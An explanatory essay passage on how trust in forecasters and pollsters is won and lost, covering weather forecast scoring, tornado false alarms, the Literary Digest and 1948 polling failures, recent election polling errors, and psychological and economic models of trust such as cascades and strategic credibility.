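If the methods hardly changed, something else must explain why the forecasts survived after 1879. Forecasters had one great advantage over astrologers, because anyone could see by the next evening whether it had rained. The office also began to publish its success rate, which it reported as 75% in 1879, 83% in 1885 and 88% in 1902. These figures were generous, since the office counted a forecast as a success if it was more than half right. Only 28% were completely right in 1879, and 53% in 1902. But the office also sent hay harvest forecasts to landowners, who did the scoring themselves, and their scores rose from 76% in 1879 to 84% in 1886.

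A high percentage of correct forecasts can mean very little when the event is rare. Glahn (2005) traces the modern argument about how to score tornado warnings back to 1884, when John Finley, a US Army meteorologist, reported that his tornado predictions had been 96.6% correct. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied that this was mostly because tornadoes are rare. Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23. In 2,680 of his 2,803 predictions, he had correctly forecast no tornado. He would have scored 98.2% by always predicting no tornado.

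Forecasters later started to state how sure they were. The US Weather Bureau began giving the public a percentage chance of rain in the mid-1960s. One wet day can't show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, but a long record can show whether it rains on about 30% of the days that get that forecast. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier had proposed a score for such forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

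The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who says 90% on a wet day gets 0.01, and one who says 90% on a dry day gets 0.81. Over many days, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe, so they can't improve it by hesitating as FitzRoy did when officials counted his false alarms.

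Nobody can rerun history to separate the effects of feedback, published scores and probabilities from the effect of better forecasts, and forecasts have improved a great deal. The Met Office page *How accurate are our public forecasts?* puts its four-day forecast level with its one-day forecast of 30 years ago. Its reviews of spring 2026, the winter before it and summer 2025 give these results:

| Forecast | Counts as right if | One day ahead | Five days ahead |
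|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature, spring 2026 | within 2°C | 95% | 77% |
| Highest temperature, winter 2025–26 | within 2°C | 96% | 74% |
| Wind speed, summer 2025 | within 5 knots | 93% | 84% |
| Wind direction, summer 2025 | within 22.5° | 88% | 57% |

Even five days ahead, the Met Office forecasts wind direction better than FitzRoy did, and on a much stricter test. Its gale warnings have improved less. In 2017 it reported a hit rate of about 91%, which normally means the share of gales that had a warning. About 15% of warnings were false alarms, compared with 25% for FitzRoy, although the rules for counting differ.

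Since 2023, AI models trained on decades of past weather have outperformed traditional models, which solve the equations of physics, on most standard measures. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading traditional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later its successor GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the leading traditional system that does the same on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both of those traditional systems, has used its own AI model alongside them since February 2025. The Centre also publishes its scores, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports a growing lead over other global centres.

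These averages mostly reflect ordinary weather. In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues found that a traditional model did better than GraphCast and other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the AI models tended to underestimate such records. The study tested models from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Automated forecasts without this kind of AI can have similar trouble. The Met Office says some of its forecasts for particular places performed poorly in July 2022, when parts of England passed 40°C for the first time.

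Many people now act on forecasts. The Met Office reports in *Forecast or reality?* that 86% of people in the area of one amber warning, the second-highest level, knew about it. Of those, 85% took action, or about 73% of everyone in the area.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Tornado warnings are a harder case. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and many forecasters worry that people will start to ignore them.

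The best-known evidence that false alarms make people less careful comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, they did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so they had to infer that false alarms had made people less careful.

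Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour. They telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, yet they did not seem to know that their county had more false alarms. About 65% of all respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although in most of these areas more than half the warnings were false. The National Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so people who hear a siren and then see heavy rain may not count it as a mistake. It is unclear how false alarms that people don't notice could change their behaviour, and some other difference between the counties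 may explain the result. Only about 11% of the sampled households took part, so the respondents may not have been typical.

A larger survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the survey gives little evidence about what would happen if false alarms became rare, because they were very common almost everywhere it covered. They made up 87% of warnings in the average participant's county, and for about 30% of participants every recent warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also describe a study by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), which found that both false alarms and misses lowered people's trust in the National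 Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings.

False alarms probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US forecasters now wait for stronger evidence before they warn, so there are fewer false alarms but more tornadoes arrive without a warning. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the harm from extra false alarms and the benefit of earlier warnings were about equal, which suggests that forecasters can't save many lives just by raising or lowering their threshold for warning.

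Stating probabilities may reduce the damage from false alarms without changing the threshold for issuing a warning. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested this in 2012. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast overnight temperature, and others also saw the chance of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more, and their trust and decisions declined less when the forecasts became less accurate. In a 2015 experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn gave participants advice on when to salt and varied how often it was a false alarm. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability improved both compliance and decisions. Both experiments were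 games with small stakes and quick feedback, so they don't show how a family would respond to a tornado warning.

### A warning worth heeding one time in twenty

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. Between 1996 and 2004, people spent 234 million hours a year heeding US tornado warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $12 an hour. Suppose a family spends an hour in the basement, worth $12, for each warning, and that staying upstairs when a tornado comes leads to injuries that cost them $1,200 on average. Sheltering is then worthwhile if the chance of a tornado is above 12 ÷ 1,200, or 1%.

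Suppose the warnings are right one time in twenty. Over a hundred warnings, the family spends $1,200 on sheltering and avoids about $6,000 in injuries, so they should shelter every time. But the chance that the first ten warnings are all false alarms is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so most families who shelter every time will have sheltered for ten hours before a warning proves right.

Ten false alarms in a row should make a family a little more doubtful. Suppose they began by thinking it equally likely that the warnings were right one time in twenty or one time in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the better rate falls from 50% to 38%. The chance that the next warning is right is then about 2%, still above the 1% at which sheltering is worthwhile. After thirty false alarms in a row, it falls just below 1%, and it becomes reasonable to stop sheltering. Even if the warnings were right one time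 in twenty, about one family in five would find that the first thirty were all false alarms. Neighbours hear the same sirens, so a whole town could stop sheltering at the same time.

A stated probability helps here, because ten false alarms are unsurprising if each warning gave only a 5% chance, whereas ten plain orders to take cover look like ten mistakes. One town has seen too few warnings to check the 5% figure, but a national weather service can check it by pooling warnings from many towns. If the figure is right, about 100 of 2,000 warnings should be followed by the predicted weather, and luck alone would rarely take the number below 80 or above 120. The pooled record can keep a town sheltering after thirty false alarms, if people there know about it and believe it applies to them.

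## Election polls: the failures of 1936 and 1948 and what followed

A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether a forecast was right, but a pollster for US presidential elections gets that check only once every four years. It happens in front of the whole country, and most people look only at whether the pollster picked the right winner.

### How the Literary Digest won its authority

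The *Literary Digest*, a weekly American magazine founded in 1890, ran the best-known election poll of the 1920s. The magazine polled a few states in 1916 and 1920 and the whole country from 1924. It mailed ballot cards to as many people as it could, about 18 million in 1928, and counted the ones that came back. Its staff took most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists. Each ballot came with a subscription form, so the poll also advertised the magazine.

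The Digest named the right winner in 1924, 1928 and 1932. Newspapers wrote of its "uncanny" accuracy. In October 1932 James Farley, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, called the poll "conclusive evidence" that the country wanted a new government, though his own candidate was ahead in it. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, compare the magazine's figures for the Republican share of the vote with the results:

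| Year | Digest poll | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 56.6% | 54.0% | +2.6 |
| 1928 | 63.3% | 58.2% | +5.1 |
| 1932 | 37.5% | 39.6% | −2.1 |
| 1936 | 54.4% | 36.5% | +17.9 |

The Digest's 1928 poll overstated Republican support in every state, but this did the magazine little harm because the Republican, Herbert Hoover, won by 17 points. Claude Robinson, who published a study of such polls in 1932, pointed out that one-sided elections hid the polls' errors. The winner led by more than 17 points in all three elections that made the Digest's name, so even a mediocre poll would have picked the winner each time.

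### The 1936 forecast

In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest sent out about 10 million ballots and got back nearly 2.4 million. On 31 October it reported that Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won with 61%, and Landon carried only Maine and Vermont.

The original article, reprinted on the website History Matters, shows that the editors knew their returns could mislead. In 1932 the ballots had put Hoover ahead in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, but the editors decided that many Democrats there had not sent theirs back and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win both states. In 1936 they again thought the Republican share in those states looked too high, but they still listed both states for Landon. They printed the national figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted" and reminded readers that the poll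 had always been correct before.

The ballots also contained a clue that the whole sample leaned Republican. About 51% of the respondents who reported a 1932 vote said they had voted Republican, when the true figure was about 40%. Chance and colleagues describe a later calculation by the statisticians Lohr and Brick, who gave less weight to people who had voted Republican in 1932 and more to those who had voted Democratic. The corrected poll has Roosevelt winning 26 states, enough to predict his victory but well short of the 46 he won.

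### Rich voters or silent voters?

The usual explanation for the Digest poll's failure is that in the Depression only well-off people had telephones and cars, and they voted Republican. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) tested this with a survey that George Gallup's polling company carried out in May 1937. A psychology student, Don Cahalan, had persuaded the company to ask people whether they had received a Digest ballot and returned it.

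After adjusting the answers to match the known election result, Lusinchi found that 54% of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt. Landon led only among people who had both, and only slightly. The larger problem was that Landon's supporters were much more likely to reply. Of every 1,000 ballots mailed, about 566 went to Roosevelt supporters and 434 to Landon supporters. About 18% of the first group and 31% of the second replied, returning 102 ballots for Roosevelt and 136 for Landon. Roosevelt therefore got 43% in the poll, although 57% of the people on the mailing list supported him.

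Roosevelt won 62.5% of the vote for the two main candidates, 19.6 points more than the poll had predicted. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 of those points to the mailing list and 13.7 to the uneven response. An earlier analysis of the same survey by the political scientist Peverill Squire had attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the response. Lusinchi objects that Squire did not correct for the survey's surplus of people who claimed to have returned their ballots. In the survey, 64% of recipients said they had, but the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi's own correction relies on a guess that the survey misrepresented people who returned their ballots and people who didn't in the same way.

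Other evidence supports Lusinchi's conclusion, however. In Chicago the Digest had sent ballots to a third of all registered voters, whether or not they had telephones. Only about one in five replied, and the poll still favoured Landon. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Cahalan telephoned a random sample of people on the Digest's list and reached 80% of them. Their votes were close to the city's actual result, but the Landon voters had been twice as likely to return their ballots.

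The mailing-list story came mainly from Gallup and his fellow pollsters, who had a business reason to tell it. Gallup had founded his company in 1935 to sell polls based on small samples that he chose to resemble the electorate. His method offered a solution if the Digest had chosen the wrong people, but nonresponse could distort any pollster's results, including his. Gallup may have believed the story, but he repeated it for decades and stopped mentioning other causes. Textbooks then adopted it, even though his own company's survey contradicted it.

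Gallup's most famous feat in 1936 fits either explanation of the Digest's error. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* reports that he predicted the Digest would give Roosevelt 44%, and the Digest's figure was 43%. He mailed cards to 3,000 people from the same kinds of lists, so he reproduced both the error from the lists and the error from polling by mail.

His forecast of the election itself was much less impressive. He gave Roosevelt 55.7% of the two-party vote, which was 6.8 points too low, but he had picked the right winner, and people praised the "astounding accuracy" of the new polls.

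### Dewey defeats Truman

By 1948 Gallup had appeared on the cover of Time. That autumn he and the other two leading pollsters, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley, predicted that the Republican Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Gallup's final figures, which Time printed after the election, were 49.5% for Dewey and 44.5% for Truman. Truman won with about 49.6% to Dewey's 45.1%.

In 1948 the pollsters stopped polling too early. Roper announced two months before the vote that he would publish no more figures unless there was a political miracle, according to polling historian W. Joseph Campbell's *Epic Miscalls and Unforeseen Landslides*, published by BRINK News. Roper's last survey for Fortune magazine showed Dewey leading Truman 44% to 31%. Gallup and Crossley had finished most of their interviews by mid-October, although Gallup's data already showed Truman gaining.

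They also relied on quota sampling. Each interviewer had to interview a set number of men, women and people in each age group, but could choose whom to approach. Middle-class interviewers tended to avoid the poorest people, who were more likely to vote Democratic. Government statisticians preferred probability sampling, which gives every person a known chance of selection and doesn't let interviewers choose whom to interview. One of them, W. Edwards Deming, had warned in 1947 that a good record did not make quota samples trustworthy if nobody could give good reasons for it.

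Journalists lent their authority to the pollsters' forecast. Newsweek asked 50 political writers who would win, and all 50 said Dewey, according to History News Network's *The Political Scientist Who Warned Us About Polls*. Many of the writers had presumably looked at the same three polls, so these may not have been 50 separate judgments. The Chicago Daily Tribune went to press on election night with the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". Afterwards a former editor of the Literary Digest told reporters that he found the failed forecast funny.

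### A quick inquiry

Gallup blamed the error on undecided voters and on supporters of the left-wing candidate Henry Wallace who switched to Truman at the end. He told Time that polling was still "an infant science". Critics doubted that it was a science at all, which worried many social scientists who used the same methods.

In a later article about 1948, Lusinchi argues that this worry explains why the Social Science Research Council, which promoted academic research, stepped in so quickly. Congress was drafting the law for a National Science Foundation, and social scientists were losing the fight to be included. Many of them considered the sample survey their best tool, so a public disgrace for polling would have helped their opponents. The Council named a committee within about ten days of the election, and newspapers were reporting its findings by 27 December.

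The committee criticised the pollsters for overconfidence. It blamed the error partly on how they handled undecided voters and late changes of mind, and partly on their sampling and interviewing. According to Lusinchi, it kept the dispute between quota and probability sampling from becoming the focus because the Council did not want to publicise divisions in its own field. Gallup called the study impartial, but the Council, unlike the men who reviewed FitzRoy's weather office, had a strong interest in the survival of the method it was judging.

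The committee's work was also limited to election forecasts. Pollsters also published figures on what Americans thought about taxes or foreign policy, and no vote would ever check those. Robert Cobb Myers pointed out this gap in the New York Times in January 1949. That year the political scientist Lindsay Rogers published *The Pollsters*, a book attacking the faith people put in polls.

### Why the Digest died and Gallup recovered

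The Digest closed within two years of its 1936 failure, while Gallup's company grew into one of the best known in the world after its 1948 failure. Both had confidently predicted the wrong winner, so that mistake doesn't explain the different outcomes. But the Digest's error was far larger, which could explain some of the difference.

The Digest's readers also had other polls to turn to. A couple of other straw polls favoured Landon too, but Gallup, Roper and Crossley all had Roosevelt ahead, so the public could conclude that one kind of poll had failed and another had worked. The astrologers' clients in Keith Thomas's account similarly left a bad astrologer for a better one. In 1948, however, all three pollsters failed, and a newspaper that dropped Gallup had no obviously better service to buy.

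Gallup could also explain what had gone wrong. In their post-mortem, the Digest's editors asked why only one in five Chicago voters had replied and why most of those were Republicans, but they did not see that the two facts helped explain each other. They insisted that they had used the same method as before, which gave readers no reason to expect a better result next time. Gallup's explanation pointed to a remedy. *Polling Accuracy*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, notes that after 1948 pollsters kept polling until the day before the vote. The next elections could show whether this remedy worked, so the explanation was more than an excuse of the kind the Azande gave for their oracle.

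Finally, many people needed Gallup's kind of polling to continue. By 1936 more than sixty newspapers paid for his results, companies used the same techniques to study their customers, and academics depended on surveys for research. The Digest's poll mainly served the Digest, which was also competing with newer weeklies such as Time and may have been in trouble anyway. I suspect the lack of a rival and the support of these users mattered most, but two cases are too few to separate the causes.

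### The errors of 2016, 2020 and 2024

Pollsters now usually measure error by the lead, meaning the gap between the two main candidates. A poll that is 2 points too high for one candidate and 2 too low for the other gets the lead wrong by 4. On this measure Gallup was about 14 points off in 1936 and 10 points off in 1948. Modern errors are much smaller. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, give these averages for presidential polls in the last two weeks of each campaign:

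| Year | National polls: average error in the lead | State polls: average error in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 2016 | 2.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 2020 | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 2024 | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |

In 2016 the national polls were more accurate than in 2012. They showed Hillary Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. But Donald Trump won the presidency through states such as Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where she had led in the polls. Forecasters who turned the polls into probabilities made the surprise worse. The Huffington Post gave Clinton a 98.2% chance of winning, which would have been reasonable only if polling errors in different states were mostly unrelated.

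State polls in 2016 included too few white voters without college degrees, so many pollsters began to correct for education. The national polls still did worse in 2020, when their error was the largest in 40 years (AAPOR, 2022). Joe Biden won, but by a much smaller margin than they had indicated.

In 2024 the state polls were the most accurate in any presidential election since 1944. Pollsters correctly showed a close race, but on average the national polls had Kamala Harris about a point ahead, and Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points.

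The best-known polling error of 2024 came from a pollster with an outstanding record. In 2021 the website FiveThirtyEight gave Ann Selzer's Iowa firm one of only four A+ grades among 592 pollsters (Ellis Insight, 2021). She was famous partly for polls that had contradicted everyone else's and turned out right. Three days before the 2024 election, her poll for the Des Moines Register put Harris ahead in Iowa by 47% to 44%. Trump won the state by 13 points. With a sample of about 800 people, chance typically moves the lead by 3 or 4 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a 16-point miss.

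Selzer adjusted her samples for traits such as age and sex, but not for how people had voted before. Pasek and colleagues found that good information about past votes could reduce errors considerably, although firms that used it in 2024 had mixed results. The Digest collected the same information in 1936 but did not use it. Selzer gave up election polling soon after the 2024 election, a step she said she had planned for more than a year. Trump sued her and the newspaper.

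### Does trust follow the error or the winner?

Pew Research Center had asked voters to grade the pollsters after each election since 1988. Its *Low Marks for Major Players in 2016 Election* (2016) reports that 30% gave them an F, the highest share in the series, and only 21% gave an A or B. In 2017, HuffPost reported a poll in which 37% of registered voters had a great deal or a good amount of trust in polls. Polls performed much better in 2024, but in May 2026 Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling* (2026) found that 29% of adults trusted polls, 33% distrusted them and 33% were neutral.

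The last two surveys suggest that one accurate year did not restore trust, but they do not show that trust fell, because they asked different questions of different groups of people. All the surveys probably overstate trust, since people who distrust polls are less likely to answer them, which is a version of the Digest's problem.

Gallup's record is still the clearest evidence that naming the winner matters more to a pollster's reputation than the average error. His error was larger in 1936 than in 1948, yet he was celebrated in 1936 and ridiculed in 1948. The 2016 election supports the same conclusion, but less clearly, because the state polls were bad that year. The reaction in 2020 shows that the size of the error also counts. Fortune (2020) wrote that most polls "got it wrong yet again", although they had named the winner.

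Whether a poll names the winner is a poor test of its accuracy, because the result depends heavily on how close the race is. Suppose a poll's errors average 2.6 points, as in 2024, and are equally likely to favour either side. If the true lead is 10 points, the poll will name the winner almost every time. If the lead is 1 point, it will do so only about 62% of the time. A voter who judged pollsters this way would trust them after an easy election and distrust them after a close one, even if their accuracy had not changed.

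Suspicion of pollsters' motives may be harder to repair than doubts about their accuracy. Polls underestimated the Republican presidential candidate in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and three consecutive errors in the same direction are rare in presidential polling. In the 2017 survey, 47% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans trusted polls. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Don't Trust Polls Very Much* found in 2025 that voters' most common answer was that pollsters had been trying to help Harris. Rasmussen is a pollster that competes with the media polls it asked about.

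The record fits honest error better than deliberate bias. If polling errors were equally likely to favor either side, they would all favor the same side in three elections in a row a quarter of the time. Polls for the 2018 and 2022 midterm elections, when Trump was not on the ballot, were almost unbiased on average, and in 2022 they leaned slightly towards the Republicans. Pollsters who wanted to help Democrats would have had the same motive in those years. A more likely cause is that some Trump voters are hard to reach and vote mainly when he is running. If so, the main source of error was again the people who don't answer polls.

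## Why trust can fall suddenly: theories and tests since 1985

The Literary Digest never recovered from one wrong forecast, while astrology survived several famous failures. Since 1985, psychologists and economists have offered three explanations of how trust can fall suddenly. Psychologists found that people often give bad news more weight than good news. Economists showed that a large crowd may be relying on the judgment of its first few members, so a little new evidence can change many people's minds. They also showed that a dishonest adviser may do best by telling the truth for a long time and then lying once.

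### Does bad news count for more than good news?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, an idea he called the asymmetry principle. He and his colleagues asked about a hundred people to imagine 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant, such as good or poor record-keeping. Participants rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

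Slovic's original paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged all the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and staff drunk at work were among the most damaging items, and a local board with the power to close the plant was among the most helpful.

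Slovic thought bad events lower trust more than good events raise it partly because accidents and lies are specific and easy to notice, while a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event. The imbalance can also be reasonable. Honest and dishonest managers may both keep tidy records, but few honest ones forge them, so a forged record is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a tidy one is of honesty. Similarly, one failed prediction can outweigh several correct ones. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which events researchers ask about.

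White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested this by dividing Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and lasting policies, such as careful staff training. The gap was much smaller for policies:

| Type of news | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
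| Policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |

They then wrote new items and used a scale from −3 to +3. For nuclear power, good and bad policies now moved trust by almost the same amount (1.69 and 1.68 points), while bad events still had nearly twice the effect of good ones. For the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably, good policies moved trust more than bad ones did.

People's existing opinions also affect how they respond to good and bad news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, surveyed people about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, these people also found bad news more informative than good news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked 396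 people in Britain similar questions about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions mostly interpreted the news to fit them. Only people with middling opinions clearly gave bad news more weight simply because it was bad.

Participants in all these studies responded to imagined news, but the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 provided a real test. Eiser and White recount that Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the explosion and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, both to an existing plant about 16 km away and to any new one, but people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

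Trust can also recover faster than the asymmetry principle suggests. In the late 1990s, British news media ran a series of negative stories about biotechnology. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* used Eurobarometer surveys, the European Union's regular opinion polls, to track British trust in the people managing biotechnology's risks. Trust fell between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002.

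How a predictor behaves after an error may matter more than the error. Eiser and White describe an experiment with eight events at a nuclear plant, covering correct warnings, correct reassurances, false alarms and misses. In one version of each event the managers were open with the public, and in the other they were not. Trust rose when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty alarm, and it rose more than after a correct warning that they announced openly. Trust fell most after a miss that the managers hid. It fell much less when they admitted that they had ignored a corroding tank, even though it had leaked poison.

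Other experiments gave similar results for vaccines, computer viruses and new drugs. In *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, White and Johnson (2010) combined seven studies by two research teams and concluded that people judge a risk manager on the ability to tell danger from safety, caution when in doubt, and openness. But each event in Eiser and White's experiments happened only once, so their work doesn't show how people respond to a long run of false alarms like those from tornado sirens.

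Eiser and White also report that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, in doctors in general. By contrast, the astrologers' clients Keith Thomas described blamed the astrologer and kept their faith in astrology.

Bad news affects trust more than good news does, which explains why a predictor can lose in a day the trust it took months to build. It doesn't easily explain why people who strongly trust a predictor would abandon it together, since they are the most likely to explain bad news away. For that to happen, either the news must be very hard to dismiss or many of the followers must have trusted the predictor less than their behaviour suggested.

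### Cascades: a large crowd with little evidence

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how sensible people can follow a predictor that many of them privately doubt. This can happen when people see what others chose but not why.

Suppose a town gets a new flood forecaster, who is equally likely to be good or poor. Each resident forms a private impression of her that has a 70% chance of being right. The residents decide one after another whether to follow her warnings, and each can see all the earlier choices. Anyone whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin.

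Rosa decides first, so she can rely only on her own impression. If she follows the forecaster, everyone can tell that her impression was favourable. This inference multiplies the odds that the forecaster is good by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33.

Ivan decides next. If his impression is favourable, he follows too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out Rosa's, and he tosses a coin. So he follows 85% of the time if the forecaster is good (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 65% of the time if she is poor (0.3 plus half of 0.7). His choice therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.85 ÷ 0.65, or 1.31. Once both have followed, the odds that the forecaster is good are 2.33 × 1.31, or about 3 to 1, a 75% chance.

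Even if Mei's impression is unfavourable, the odds are still 1.31 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, so she follows. She would have followed whatever her impression was, so nobody learns anything from her choice. Every later resident faces the same decision. Even after a thousand people have followed the forecaster, their choices justify only 75% confidence in the forecaster, although they look like overwhelming evidence from outside.

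If the forecaster is good, the chance that Rosa and Ivan both follow her is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. The chance that both refuse is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next two people start again. So the town makes the wrong choice in 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%, of cases. The figure is the same if she is a poor forecaster. After four people, a cascade has begun 96% of the time. If a hundred residents had compared their impressions openly, they would almost certainly have reached the right answer.

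A cascade that starts on so little evidence is also easy to break. Suppose the local newspaper publishes one unfavourable finding about the forecaster, no more reliable than one resident's impression. Each resident can now combine the crowd's evidence, the finding and their own impression:

| Resident's own impression | Belief in "good" before the finding | Belief after the finding | Choice after the finding |
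|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 88% | 75% | Stays |
| Unfavourable | 57% | 36% | Leaves |

The residents with doubts leave, although their belief has fallen by only 21 points. Their reliance changes more than their belief because their belief was just above the level needed to follow and is now just below it. Even a finding that is right only 57% of the time would make them leave.

If residents reconsider one at a time and can see who has already left, two departures in a row are enough to make everyone after them leave, even those with a favourable impression. The town ends up abandoning a poor forecaster 62% of the time and a good one 11% of the time. If all the residents reconsider at once, without seeing what others do, about 70% of them leave a poor forecaster but only 30% leave a good one. The number who leave then shows everyone whether the forecaster is good, which they could have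 learned at the start by comparing their impressions.

Trust can sometimes fall even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose residents suspect that someone of unknown quality has quietly taken over the forecaster's job. If they think the chance of this is more than about one in five, the doubters start acting on their own impressions again, even if the suspicion is false.

### Do real crowds behave like this?

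The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, gives several examples of people following others' choices. In experiments, professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' wrong choices instead of their own evidence. Patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. When researchers ran separate copies of an online music market in which people could see what others had downloaded, the same songs did well in one copy and badly in another, because early choices that were partly luck influenced later ones.

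The historical examples are less convincing. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 article describes a New Mexico village where growers took up a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This may have been a cascade, but the growers had eaten the corn by then, so they could also have been learning from their own experience.

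Cascades also need particular conditions. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) explains that wrong cascades don't form if some people can have extremely strong private evidence, because someone who is certain that the forecaster is poor will eventually ignore the crowd. Cascades are also less likely when people can partly follow a forecaster instead of only accepting or rejecting the forecast. For example, a resident who follows the forecaster but still buys some sandbags shows her neighbours that she has doubts.

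People also conform because they may be punished for dissent, or because they benefit from doing the same as everyone else, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. These kinds of conformity become more stable as more people join, whereas later followers add no stability to a cascade.

Frequent public checks can protect against wrong cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private impressions are right 75% of the time, a crowd of a thousand settles on the right choice 81% of the time without any public findings. An average of one finding per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But a weak finding published before anyone has chosen can do harm, because the first few people may ignore their own impressions and the whole crowd then follows the finding. In their 2021 survey, they note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high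 court of ancient Israel, avoided a similar problem by voting in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges could not copy the senior ones.

### An adviser who waits for the big question

Both of these accounts can hold even if the predictor is entirely honest. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be dishonest. That person doesn't know the adviser's motives and can learn about them only from what the adviser does.

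In a simple example, a client asks an adviser ten yes-or-no questions. The stake is 1 on each of the first nine questions and 100 on the last. She wins the stake if she acts on a true answer and loses it if she acts on a false one. After each question, she learns whether the answer was true. An honest adviser always tells the truth, while an opposed adviser wins whatever she loses and loses whatever she wins. She thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is honest.

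Suppose the adviser is opposed. If he lies on the first question, he wins 1, but she catches him and never listens again. If he tells the truth nine times and lies on the last question, he loses 9 and then wins 100, which leaves him 91 ahead. So he tells the truth until the last question.

The client learns nothing about the adviser's honesty from his nine true answers, because a dishonest adviser would have given them too. Her belief that he is honest therefore stays at 80%. The same problem arises with predictors who differ only on rare days, but here the dishonest adviser creates it on purpose. The client is still right to act on his last answer, because on average she gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. But one client in five loses 100 without warning.

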